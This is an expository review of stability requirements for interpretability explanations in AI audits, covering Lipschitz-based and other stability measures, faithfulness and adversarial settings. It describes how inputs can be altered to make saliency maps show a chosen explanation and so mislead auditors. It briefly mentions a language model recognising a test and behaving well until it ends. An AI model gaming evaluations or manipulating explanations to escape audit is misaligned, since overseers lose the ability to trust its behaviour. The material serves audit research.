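# Stability under small input changes as a requirement for explanations used in AI audits

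## What auditors use explanations for, and what stability means

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit roughly as an independent, evidence-based evaluation of a system, usually against a standard, a regulation or an ethical guideline. Many audits of artificial intelligence (AI) examine only what a system does, including how often it errs and for which people. In others, auditors also try to find out why the system behaved as it did, and for that they need explanations. An explanation is any output of an interpretability method that someone offers as an account of why a model behaved as it did. It is stable if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the explanation. Many explanations in common use are not stable, which raises the question of whether audits should require stability.

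In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) gave an image classifier a photograph of a dog, which it labelled "bull mastiff" with a probability of 0.7308. They then searched for a tiny change to the photograph that would alter the explanation, a map of the pixels that mattered for the label, as much as possible. The altered photograph looks almost identical to the original, and the classifier gave it the same label with a probability of 0.7307, but the two explanations look very different. An auditor who put both photographs in the file would have two different explanations for the same decision and no way to tell from the file which one to believe.

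The two researchers were looking for the worst change they could find, and with photographs of this size they could run the search on only a few images. The case proves that such pairs exist, but not that they are common. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) reports a broader count for text, in which explanations of small language models, with 110 to 125 million parameters, changed in 47 percent of cases when the input varied slightly.

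### Attributions, dictionary features and circuits

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance. When a bank refuses a loan, the input features are things like income, outstanding debt and late payments. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) describes the attribution method SHAP as widespread in credit-risk work. SHAP divides the model's prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. If late payments receive the largest share, the auditor concludes that they drove the refusal. If the applicant's postcode receives it, the auditor has a possible case of discrimination to investigate. Attributions can also carry legal weight, because lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and researchers have proposed attribution methods for drafting these notices (Shanklin, Němeček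 and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

For an image, the input features are pixels, and the attribution is a heat map laid over the picture, called a saliency map. The simplest kind records, for each pixel, how fast the score for the predicted label changes as that pixel changes. An auditor of the dog classifier would hope to find the weight on the dog, because weight on the background would suggest that the model has learned a shortcut.

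Attributions show which parts of the input mattered, but not what the model did with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses this limit. To look inside the model, an auditor has to read its activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large learned list, called a dictionary. Researchers usually label each dictionary feature in words after reading the texts that activate it most.

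AI companies already use these readings when they assess their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February 2026, reports that the company tried dictionary features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the web page *White-Box Interpretability* lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". If "security bypass" were active while a coding model edited a configuration file, an auditor would be inclined to conclude that the model represents the edit as a way around a safeguard, even if its written answer describes the edit as routine. That inference depends heavily on the label, and Barez and colleagues warn that many dictionary features may have no causal role in the model.

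A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. The standard example, which Barez and colleagues also use, explains how a small language model continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model predicts C. The circuit has two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first head copies into every position a record of the previous token, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the final B, the second head locates the position with that record and raises the probability of C. An auditor would conclude from this that the model is copying from the prompt. If C were a customer's account number, this would suggest that the number came from the prompt rather than from something the model had memorised in training.

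### Stability as a formula

Write E(x) for the explanation of the model's output at the input x, in the form of a list of numbers: one score per pixel, one activation per dictionary feature, or a one or zero for each connection that a circuit includes or leaves out. Let x′ be a second input. The explanation is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that, for every pair of inputs,

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

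The double bars denote the size of a difference. The smallest L that satisfies the inequality is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. With L = 5, changing the input by 0.01 changes the explanation by at most 0.05.

The condition is stricter than it looks because it rules out jumps. Suppose a bank's refusal notice lists the four most important reasons, and an applicant's fourth and fifth reasons are nearly tied. A tiny difference in income can swap them, which changes a whole entry in the list. As that difference shrinks, the ratio of the change in the list to the change in income grows without limit, so no finite L exists. This can happen even if the scores the bank used to rank the reasons change smoothly.

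The formula as written is global, meaning that one L must hold for every pair of inputs, however far apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reject this version for explanations because there is no reason to expect a uniform account of very distant inputs, and they use a local version instead. An explanation is locally Lipschitz if around every input x₀ there is some distance δ within which the inequality holds between x₀ and its neighbours, where both δ and L may depend on x₀. The global version also has a practical problem. The largest ratio anywhere sets L, so a single unstable spot far from any real applicant can make L large for the whole system, and an auditor can't use it to judge the case under review. With the local version, the auditor can measure how stable the explanation is near a particular applicant or prompt.

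The word "local" has a second use, easily confused with that one. A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the whole model. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a global explanation does not vary with x, so the question of stability under input changes does not arise for it. Circuits can be of either kind. Researchers derive some from a set of prompts that exercise a capability and others from a single prompt, and only single-prompt circuits have an E(x) that can change when x does.

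The Lipschitz condition holds the model fixed and changes the input, so it does not cover everything that people call stability. Some studies compare explanations across different models. Lin and Wang trained 100 credit-default models that differed only in their random seed and compared how SHAP ranked the features in each. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that when models of different types made identical predictions, their explanations credited different features in more than a third of cases.

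### Faithfulness

A stable explanation can still lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge would then weigh reasons the model never used and have no cue to suspect this.

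They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights indicate correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. So an auditor cannot establish faithfulness by asking whether users found the explanations helpful.

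Direct tests exist, but they can conflict. The sufficiency test keeps only the words that the explanation picked out and checks whether the model's score holds up. The comprehensiveness test deletes those words and checks whether the score falls. Suppose a film review contains the word "dreadful" twice, and an explanation picks out only one of the two. It may well pass the sufficiency test, since one "dreadful" is enough for a negative score, and fail the comprehensiveness test, since the other is still there. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between tests must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

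Stability does not replace this work. A method that returned the same map for every image would have a Lipschitz constant of zero, the best possible score, and would be worthless. For some models, though, an explanation can be both stable and faithful. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its weights are the same for every input, so reporting them gives an explanation with both properties. In a toy problem with two input features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. For a two-layer neural network, the explanations of some neighbouring points differed considerably.

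### Why an auditor might want stability, and the main doubt

Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." Auditors who prepare their own test inputs will not have identical ones, so if explanations change sharply between near-identical inputs, the auditors' findings may differ too. How well AI auditors agree in practice is unknown. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) leaves the question open and suggests giving several auditors the same system. Stability would help with only one source of disagreement, since two auditors who use different tool settings can still disagree about the same input.

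Stability also matters for fairness, because two applicants who have nearly the same finances and are both refused should be given nearly the same reasons. If one is told the reason was debt and the other is told it was length of employment, one of them may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

Probably the strongest practical reason to require stability is that auditors work from samples. An auditor can read a few hundred explanations of a system that makes millions of decisions, and has to assume that each one holds for similar cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola base their argument on this point: an explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly constant near that input. Subhash and colleagues observe that users make the same assumption anyway, and may act wrongly when it fails. They add that instability allows manipulation, because someone who can alter an input imperceptibly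 can choose which explanation appears.

The main doubt about requiring stability is that a model may reason differently on similar inputs even when its decisions are similar. Much of the case for stability assumes otherwise. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption in much earlier research: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, an explanation that changes while the decision stays the same must be unfaithful. But if a network computes almost the same score in different ways for two neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation will change, and one that stays the same will be false for at least one of them.

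Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves with the example of an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, where the noise matters more for some images than for others. They think an explanation used for debugging should probably include the noisy pixels. An explanation for someone who wants to learn about the thing the model predicts should, in their view, leave the noise out, and so be more stable than the model itself. An audit seems much closer to debugging. If the reasons behind a lender's model's decisions change sharply from one applicant to the next, the auditor wants to know, and a more stable explanation would hide the fault.

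### Co-operative and adversarial settings

How much this matters depends on who produces the explanation and what they want from it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a setting co-operative when the provider and the reader of an explanation share a goal, as when developers debug their own model or a company builds a diagnostic aid with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has an incentive to supply an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal.

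The bank can influence the explanation without lying. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data against which some methods compare the applicant, and the exact model, since many models are about equally accurate. Bordt and colleagues show that on a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) agreed on 94 percent of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the two models differently at a point where both made the same prediction. They also studied counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have altered the decision, such as a higher income. On a German credit dataset, every individual had more than 100 such explanations with a common type of model.

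A stability requirement would remove some of this freedom. It would expose a provider whose explanations change sharply after trivial edits to the input, but it would not stop a provider from trying several stable methods and submitting the one whose explanations never point to the postcode. Bordt and colleagues include robustness to small input changes among the properties an outside examiner could check just by querying the system. However, they advise an examiner who can query the system to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, including for discrimination.

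This is hard to fault for a loan model, because discrimination shows in the decisions. It is less convincing for a language model that may recognise a test and behave well until it ends, which Barez and colleagues give as one reason for examining internals. Here too, the setting can change for the same developer. Reading dictionary features to find faults before release is co-operative, but submitting them to a regulator may not be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful explanations of single decisions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions, even when the provider is trying to help.

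## How the stability of an explanation is measured

An auditor who wants to limit instability needs a way to measure it. The exact Lipschitz constant is almost never available, because finding it would mean comparing an input with all its neighbours, so researchers estimate it or measure something related. Their measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and each has a weakness that matters in an audit.

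### The largest ratio near an input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turn the local Lipschitz condition into an estimate:

L̂(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

In their experiments ε is 0.1. They look for the worst x′ with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Every trial requires a new explanation, which is slow, so they allowed 200 trials per input, and only 40 for SHAP and LIME. (LIME queries the model on altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the answers and reports its weights.)

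Because the search can miss the worst neighbour, L̂ is a lower bound on the true constant near x. A high value proves that the explanation is unstable there, but a low value may only mean that the search was too short. An auditor who receives a low value from a provider should ask how many trials the search used.

Like the toy problem with LIME and SHAP, the larger experiments found unstable explanations for non-linear models. With random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, the search found extremely close inputs with considerably different explanations. The researchers also compared seven attribution methods on a neural network that classified handwritten digits. Small worst-case changes to the input significantly affected all seven, LIME the most. They conclude that methods that query the model on altered inputs are less stable than methods based on gradients, the rates at which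 the model's score changes with each input feature.

LIME may also have done poorly because it draws its altered copies at random. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs on the same image that produced different maps. If two runs typically differ by 0.05, an input change of 0.001 gives a ratio of about 50, even if the input change had no effect. For a randomized method like this, an auditor should fix the random seed or average many runs before computing the ratio, and report the difference between runs separately.

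### The largest change within a fixed distance

The ratio can also grow without limit when the explanation is a gradient. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The gradient can jump where a unit switches on or off. If two inputs on either side of that jump move closer together, their gradients can still differ by a fixed amount, so the ratio keeps rising.

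Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is

max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Maximum sensitivity is finite whenever the explanation's scores are bounded. If the ratio near x never exceeds L, maximum sensitivity is at most L · r. The reverse does not hold, because an explanation that jumps by 0.1 at a switch can have a maximum sensitivity of 0.1 even though no finite L exists. An audit that uses this measure therefore drops the Lipschitz condition and requires only that any jumps be small.

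Yeh and colleagues estimate the sensitivity of an explanation by drawing random points within a set radius of the input and taking the largest change they see in the explanation. They tested integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as a blank image, to the actual one. It scored 0.47 on handwritten digits and 0.93 on photographs, while SHAP scored 0.35 on the digits. Such a score means little without the radius, because an auditor can't infer from it how much the explanation changes at a tenth of that distance.

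Random sampling is also a weak way to find a maximum when the input is large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A random change to it typically has only about 1/388 of its length along any one chosen direction (388 is the square root of 150,528). If the explanation is sensitive mainly in one direction, random samples will hardly test that direction. This is why it took a deliberate search to find the altered dog photograph.

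### Changes in the ranking

People who read an explanation often look only at which features rank highest. Top-k overlap is the share of features that appear in both lists when the k highest-scoring features are listed before and after the input changes. Gan and colleagues use it for explanations of text, together with the standard deviation of the feature scores. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" differently, to mean that adding a few features to the selected ones leaves the prediction unchanged.

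Rank correlation compares the whole order. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and dᵢ is the number of places by which feature i has moved. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. For a sense of scale, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If a slight change of input brings ρ down to that level, it has reordered the features about as much as switching methods would.

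Top-k overlap and Spearman's ρ both ignore the size of the scores. Overlap also ignores the order within the top k, while Spearman's ρ gives the bottom of the list the same weight as the top. In a model with hundreds of features, most of the list may be scores near zero whose order is largely noise.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure how far down a feature ranking can be trusted. They run a randomised explanation method 50 times on the same input and record how each feature's score varies. A ranking is k-stable if the scores of the top k features overlap little enough across runs to meet a threshold the user sets. With random forests on four datasets, SHAP had at least as many trustworthy ranks as LIME for 74 to 100 percent of inputs. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, the separation between two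 features depends only on the gap between their mean scores divided by that width. Features with nearly equal scores therefore have no reliable order, even when the input stays the same.

### Change relative to the model

None of these measures includes the model's behaviour. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that this assumes the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points, then shifted some of the points slightly. The network's predictions stayed the same, but for some shifted points its internal activations changed greatly and resembled those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such a case because the model's behaviour has changed.

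Their relative stability divides the proportional change in the explanation by a change D:

max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(D, c)

The division by E(x) is feature by feature, c is a small positive number that prevents division by zero, and the outer maximum covers neighbours with the same predicted label. There are three versions:

- for relative input stability, D is the proportional change in the input;
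- for relative representation stability, D is the proportional change in the model's internal activations;
- for relative output stability, D is the change in the model's raw output scores.

Despite its name, a higher relative representation stability means a less stable explanation. If an attribution changes by 20 percent when the activations change by 40 percent, the value is 0.5. If the attribution changes by the same 20 percent when the activations change by only 0.1 percent, the value is 200.

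The choice of D, the quantity by which the change in an explanation is divided, matters most when a model reaches almost the same output in different ways for two neighbouring inputs. This case is the main reason to doubt requiring stability, because a faithful explanation will change between the two inputs. Under relative output stability, that change counts as a serious fault, because D measures the change in the output and is close to zero. Under relative representation stability it does not, because D measures the change in the model's activations, which have also moved. Relative representation stability therefore seems the better measure for an audit of why a model behaved as it did, but it requires access to the model's internals and a choice of layer. It can also be too lenient. If the activations are erratic in ways that do not affect the output, D is large and an erratic explanation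 is rated as stable.

Measuring stability by proportional change can let features that hardly matter dominate the result. An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200 percent, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.5 has changed by 17 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on credit, bail and income data, using 100 inputs per dataset and 50 random perturbations of each input. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on relative representation stability and relative output stability. Median scores for relative input stability were always lower than for the other two measures, which the researchers attribute to the size of the input differences in the denominator. An auditor therefore can't compare a score on one measure with a limit set for another.

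Relative input stability provably cannot exceed relative representation stability multiplied by a constant for how strongly the network magnifies input changes. On the income data, this upper bound was on average 233 percent above the measured value, which is too loose to be a useful limit.

### Average change under ordinary noise

The Explanation Reliability Index of Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, replaces the worst change with the average one. Let Δ(x), the drift, be the average distance between E(x) and the explanation after a small random change. The index is

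ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

The index equals 1 when the explanation does not change and 0.5 when the drift is 1. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a simpler, related measure, the change in the explanation integrated over a neighbourhood. The version of the index that adds random noise to the input measures stability in the sense used here. Other versions compare explanations across successive moments in a time series, successive checkpoints of a model in training, slightly different data distributions, or inputs with and without a duplicated feature.

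An average has a practical advantage over a maximum because the auditor can know how accurate the estimate is. If every distance lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the mean of 500 random trials is within about 0.06 of the true average. No number of random trials gives a similar guarantee for the maximum without further assumptions.

Sengupta and colleagues used 500 samples in their benchmark, which covers brain recordings (EEG), motion-sensor data and Norwegian electricity load. The table gives the drift for four methods and a random control. DeepLIFT traces the difference from a reference input back through the network, and permutation importance shuffles a feature's values to measure how much the model relies on it.

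| Method | Noise: EEG | Noise: motion | Noise: load | Time: EEG | Time: motion | Time: load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.755 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.875 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.948 |
| Permutation importance | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.475 | 0.418 | 0.937 |
| Random explanations | 7.066 | 32.556 | 6.356 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

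Under noise, the index is between 0.50 and 0.57 for the four real methods, and random explanations do far worse, as they should. In the temporal version, however, random explanations have the lowest drift in the table on all three datasets. A score that ranks meaningless explanations first can't measure quality, so an audit should not rely on the temporal version as it stands.

Other entries in the benchmark should also be read with caution. The researchers' own method, MCIR, has a drift of exactly zero throughout by construction. One drift for SHAP across model checkpoints is negative, which is impossible for an average of distances. Parts of the appendix compute the index as one minus the drift, which would give integrated gradients about 0.003 under noise instead of 0.50.

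A fixed pass mark would mean different things for different kinds of data. On small photographs, integrated gradients had an index of 0.99 under noise, compared with about 0.50 in the table. Sengupta and colleagues left the image results out of their main comparison because they do not consider image drift directly comparable with drift for tabular data and time series.

They also checked whether stable explanations were useful, by measuring how well each explanation's top-ranked features predicted the target. The gradient multiplied by the input had a temporal index of only 0.21, but its top features accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the target. A constant explanation had an index of 1, and its top features accounted for none of the variation.

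### Two explanations that change places

The measures can give very different results. For example, two applicants are refused a loan, and each explanation divides the importance among debt, income and late payments, in that order. Each applicant's input changes by 0.05.

The first applicant's attributions move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Two scores have changed by 0.1, so the size of the change is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. The second applicant's attributions move from (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), a change of about 0.028. If these were the only neighbours, the measures would give:

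| Measure | First applicant | Second applicant | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change divided by input change | 2.83 | 0.57 | second |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.141 | 0.028 | second |
| Explanation Reliability Index | 0.88 | 0.97 | second |
| Same top feature | yes | no | first |
| Overlap of the top two | 100% | 100% | equal |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0.5 | first |

The first explanation is five times less stable by the ratio, yet debt remains the main reason for the refusal. The second explanation has barely changed, but its main reason has switched from debt to income. An auditor who reads the numbers would probably consider the second applicant's explanation unchanged, since three factors matter about equally before and after. But if the applicant is told only the main reason, the explanation they receive is completely different.

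If each score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, Conti and colleagues' separation measure, which runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.55 for the second applicant's top two features and almost 1 for the first applicant's. The mistake is then to name a single main reason when the scores do not support one. An audit should measure the stability of what the recipient sees, and a provider could pass more easily by reporting near-ties as ties.

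### Three choices that decide the score

The stability ratio divides the change in an explanation by the distance between the inputs, so the first step is to decide how to measure that distance. Suppose an attribution changes by 0.1 when income rises by 500 euros. The ratio is 0.0002 if the file records income in euros, and 0.2 if it records income in thousands of euros. Under a limit of 0.01, the explanation would pass with the first file and fail with the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their estimate unitless, but that is true only if the features have been put on a common scale. They also say that no single value is ideal, and use the estimate only to compare methods.

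Whether two applicants count as neighbours also depends on the units. With income in thousands of euros and age in years, a radius of 0.1 allows differences of up to 100 euros in income and five weeks in age. With income in euros, the same radius allows an income difference of only ten cents. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units, but an applicant's stability score then depends on the population used to calculate the standard deviation. Relative input stability uses proportional change, which depends on where the scale puts zero. A rise from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius is 5 percent, but the same rise measured in kelvins is about 0.3 percent.

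For images, the formula for the length of a change matters as much as the units. If each of the photograph's 150,528 numbers changes by 0.01, the length is 0.01 when measured as the largest single change, and about 3.9 when measured as the square root of the summed squares. Dividing the same change in the explanation by these two lengths gives ratios that differ by a factor of 388.

As the loan example showed, the choice of distance between explanations can change the result, and so can the form in which a method reports its scores. For the digits, Yeh and colleagues measured a maximum sensitivity of 0.86 for the plain gradient and 0.56 for the gradient multiplied by the image, and they advise comparing the two forms separately. Sengupta and colleagues recomputed their index with three distances and found that the ranking of methods stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of at least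 0.92. This suggests that the choice among distances between score lists matters little, but none of the three compares only the top features, and the loan example gives the opposite result when only those are compared.

Measuring the worst case instead of the average can reverse the verdict on whether an explanation is stable. If an explanation stays the same for 99 percent of neighbours and changes by 1 for the rest, its average drift is 0.01 and its index is 0.99, but its maximum sensitivity is 1. Fifty random perturbations, the number Agarwal and colleagues used for each input, would miss every neighbour that changes the explanation about 60 percent of the time. The average is the right measure if the auditor is concerned about sensor noise or rounding. If someone with an interest in the result can choose the input, the auditor needs the worst case and should look for it with a search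 instead of random draws.

### Text and other discrete inputs

For text, the Lipschitz condition on its own requires almost nothing. A common distance between two texts is the edit distance d, the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Two distinct texts are always at least one edit apart. Suppose the explanation is bounded, so that ‖E(x)‖ never exceeds some number B. Then for any two distinct texts

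‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ 2B ≤ 2B · d(x, x′)

The first step holds because two lists of size at most B can differ by at most 2B, and the second because d is at least 1. Every bounded explanation is therefore Lipschitz with a constant of at most 2B, however erratic it is. If the attributions are never negative and add up to 1, the constant is at most √2, which is the change when all the importance moves from one word to another. The local condition is weaker still. If the neighbourhood extends only half an edit, it contains no other text, so the inequality holds even for L = 0.

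A rule that explanations of a language model "must be Lipschitz" would thus exclude nothing, and only the size of the constant is informative. The constant is the largest change in the explanation that any single edit can cause, because single edits can turn any text into any other, and the total change in the explanation cannot exceed the sum of the changes along the way. Finding the constant is still hard, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a text of 100 words has about five million one-word replacements.

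Single edits can differ in how much they change the meaning of a text. Inserting "not" into "the customer has paid" and correcting a misspelt name are each one edit, but a faithful explanation may have to change a great deal after the first and hardly at all after the second. Inserting a word also makes the list of word scores longer, so the auditor needs a rule for matching the old words to the new ones before computing any difference.

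For categorical data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoid the search by computing the largest ratio only over pairs of real test examples that lie within ε of each other. They applied this method to about 600 criminal-justice records. The calculation is easy and every neighbour is a real case, but an example with no close neighbour in the test set gets no score. For text, an auditor can instead write paraphrases to use as neighbours. Feature sensitivity, for example, is the probability that a dictionary feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it.

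## Why saliency maps change when the prediction does not

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the model's score. The score can be very stable while its gradient jumps, and a function of two inputs is enough to see why. Suppose a lender rates an applicant's risk by the worse of two numbers, x₁ for debt and x₂ for late payments:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The right-hand side is a network with a single ReLU. The rating never changes faster than the input, so if neither number changes by more than 0.01, the larger of the two cannot either.

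Suppose an applicant's rating is the larger of two numbers, the first for debt and the second for late payments. Applicants with (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both get a rating of 1.00. For the first applicant, debt is the larger number, so the rating rises one for one with debt and does not change with late payments, which gives a gradient of (1, 0). For the second applicant, the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs differ by √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014 and the gradients by √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.414, a ratio of 100. With 0.999 in place of 0.99, the ratio would be 1,000. It grows without limit as the inputs get closer, so the gradient explanation has no finite Lipschitz constant, although the rating has a constant of 1.

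An auditor can't infer that a model's gradient is stable because its output is. If the output never changes more than K times as fast as the input, the gradient is never longer than K, so the gradients at two inputs can differ by at most 2K. But they can differ by nearly that much even when the inputs are almost identical. Only a limit on the second derivative, the rate at which the gradient changes, would prevent this.

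Whether an explanation jumps also depends on the attribution method. Integrated gradients with a reference input of (0, 0) jump just as the gradient does, from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), because debt is the larger number all the way from the reference to the first applicant. SHAP with the same reference averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the features. It gives the first applicant 0.505 for debt and 0.495 for late payments, and the second applicant the reverse, so it changes no faster than the input. The gradient correctly indicates that a small fall in the first applicant's late payments would not change the rating. SHAP gives late payments almost half the credit because they alone would have produced almost the same rating.

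An image classifier contains many ReLUs, which, as Sarpong and Commey describe, make its prediction piecewise linear in the input and its gradient piecewise constant. The prediction is continuous across the boundaries between pieces, but the gradient changes abruptly. A small change that moves an image across a boundary can therefore produce a different saliency map while barely changing the score.

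### Random and deliberate changes to photographs

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which much of the later work builds on, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) measured how much saliency maps can change when the prediction does not. They took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that the small convolutional network SqueezeNet classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed saliency maps using the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They then changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

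The baseline moved every pixel value up or down at random. The other methods searched for changes that kept the label but reduced the importance of the top-ranked pixels, shifted the map's centre of mass as far as possible, or concentrated the importance in a region chosen beforehand.

Random noise alone changed the ranking so much that, with all three methods, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated maps of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) would share about 2 percent of their top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little, however, and a person would probably judge them more alike than the overlap suggests.

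The deliberate changes reduced both the overlap and Spearman's rank correlation much further, and visibly changed the maps. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled as a trailer truck, the importance moved to a cloud above the truck. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the difference between random and deliberate changes with the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives that records how each entry of the gradient responds to each input feature. If S is the score for the predicted label and δ is a small change to the image, then

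∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H · δ

For a linear model H is zero and the map cannot change. For a single smooth unit, S = g(w · x), every entry of the map changes by the proportion

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

The size of w · δ depends on the direction of the change. Random noise in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has only about 1/388 of its length along any one direction, including that of the weights w. If the weights are all the same size, a change whose signs match theirs lies entirely along w, so it has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same length. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the factor is only 55. This fits their finding that maps for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 images, were more stable than maps for ImageNet.

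A single unit still cannot reproduce the experiment, because every entry of its map changes by the same proportion. The ranking of the pixels therefore stays the same, and the direction that changes the map most is also the one that changes the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues show analytically that these directions can differ in a network with two layers. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the directions can be orthogonal. When they are, changing the input along the direction that most affects the map barely changes the prediction.

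Influence functions, which explain a prediction by its training data rather than by a map of pixels, also have this problem. They estimate which training examples would most affect the model's error on an input if given more or less weight in training. An auditor could use them to trace a bad decision to mislabelled data. Ghorbani and colleagues retrained the last layer of a larger network, Inception, on 1,000 images of roses and sunflowers, and then altered 200 test images by at most 8 per pixel value. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the network became more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, while the most influential training images became pink and red roses. Random noise had much less effect here, reducing the rank correlation only to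 0.8 at a slightly larger size.

The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. The maps differ because that sensitivity differs, just as the lender's rating responds to different numbers for the two applicants. An unstable gradient map can therefore be faithful at both inputs and still be poor evidence about similar cases. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken.

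### Maps chosen in advance

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose a target saliency map first, then looked for a change to the image that would produce it. They tested six methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and three methods that pass the score back through the network using modified rules (guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution).

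For each method, they ran 100 trials with random ImageNet photographs and VGG-16, a convolutional network. In each trial, they took the target map from one photograph and altered another until its map closely resembled the target. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. In another demonstration, the map was a line of text saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, and the network gave them the same labels. The median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Three other convolutional networks gave comparable results.

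A provider that supplies the test images could alter them to produce the saliency maps it wants, such as maps that avoid the background even if the classifier relies on it. This is more serious for an audit than a disordered map, which may make the auditor suspicious, because a map the provider has chosen can look like a good explanation.

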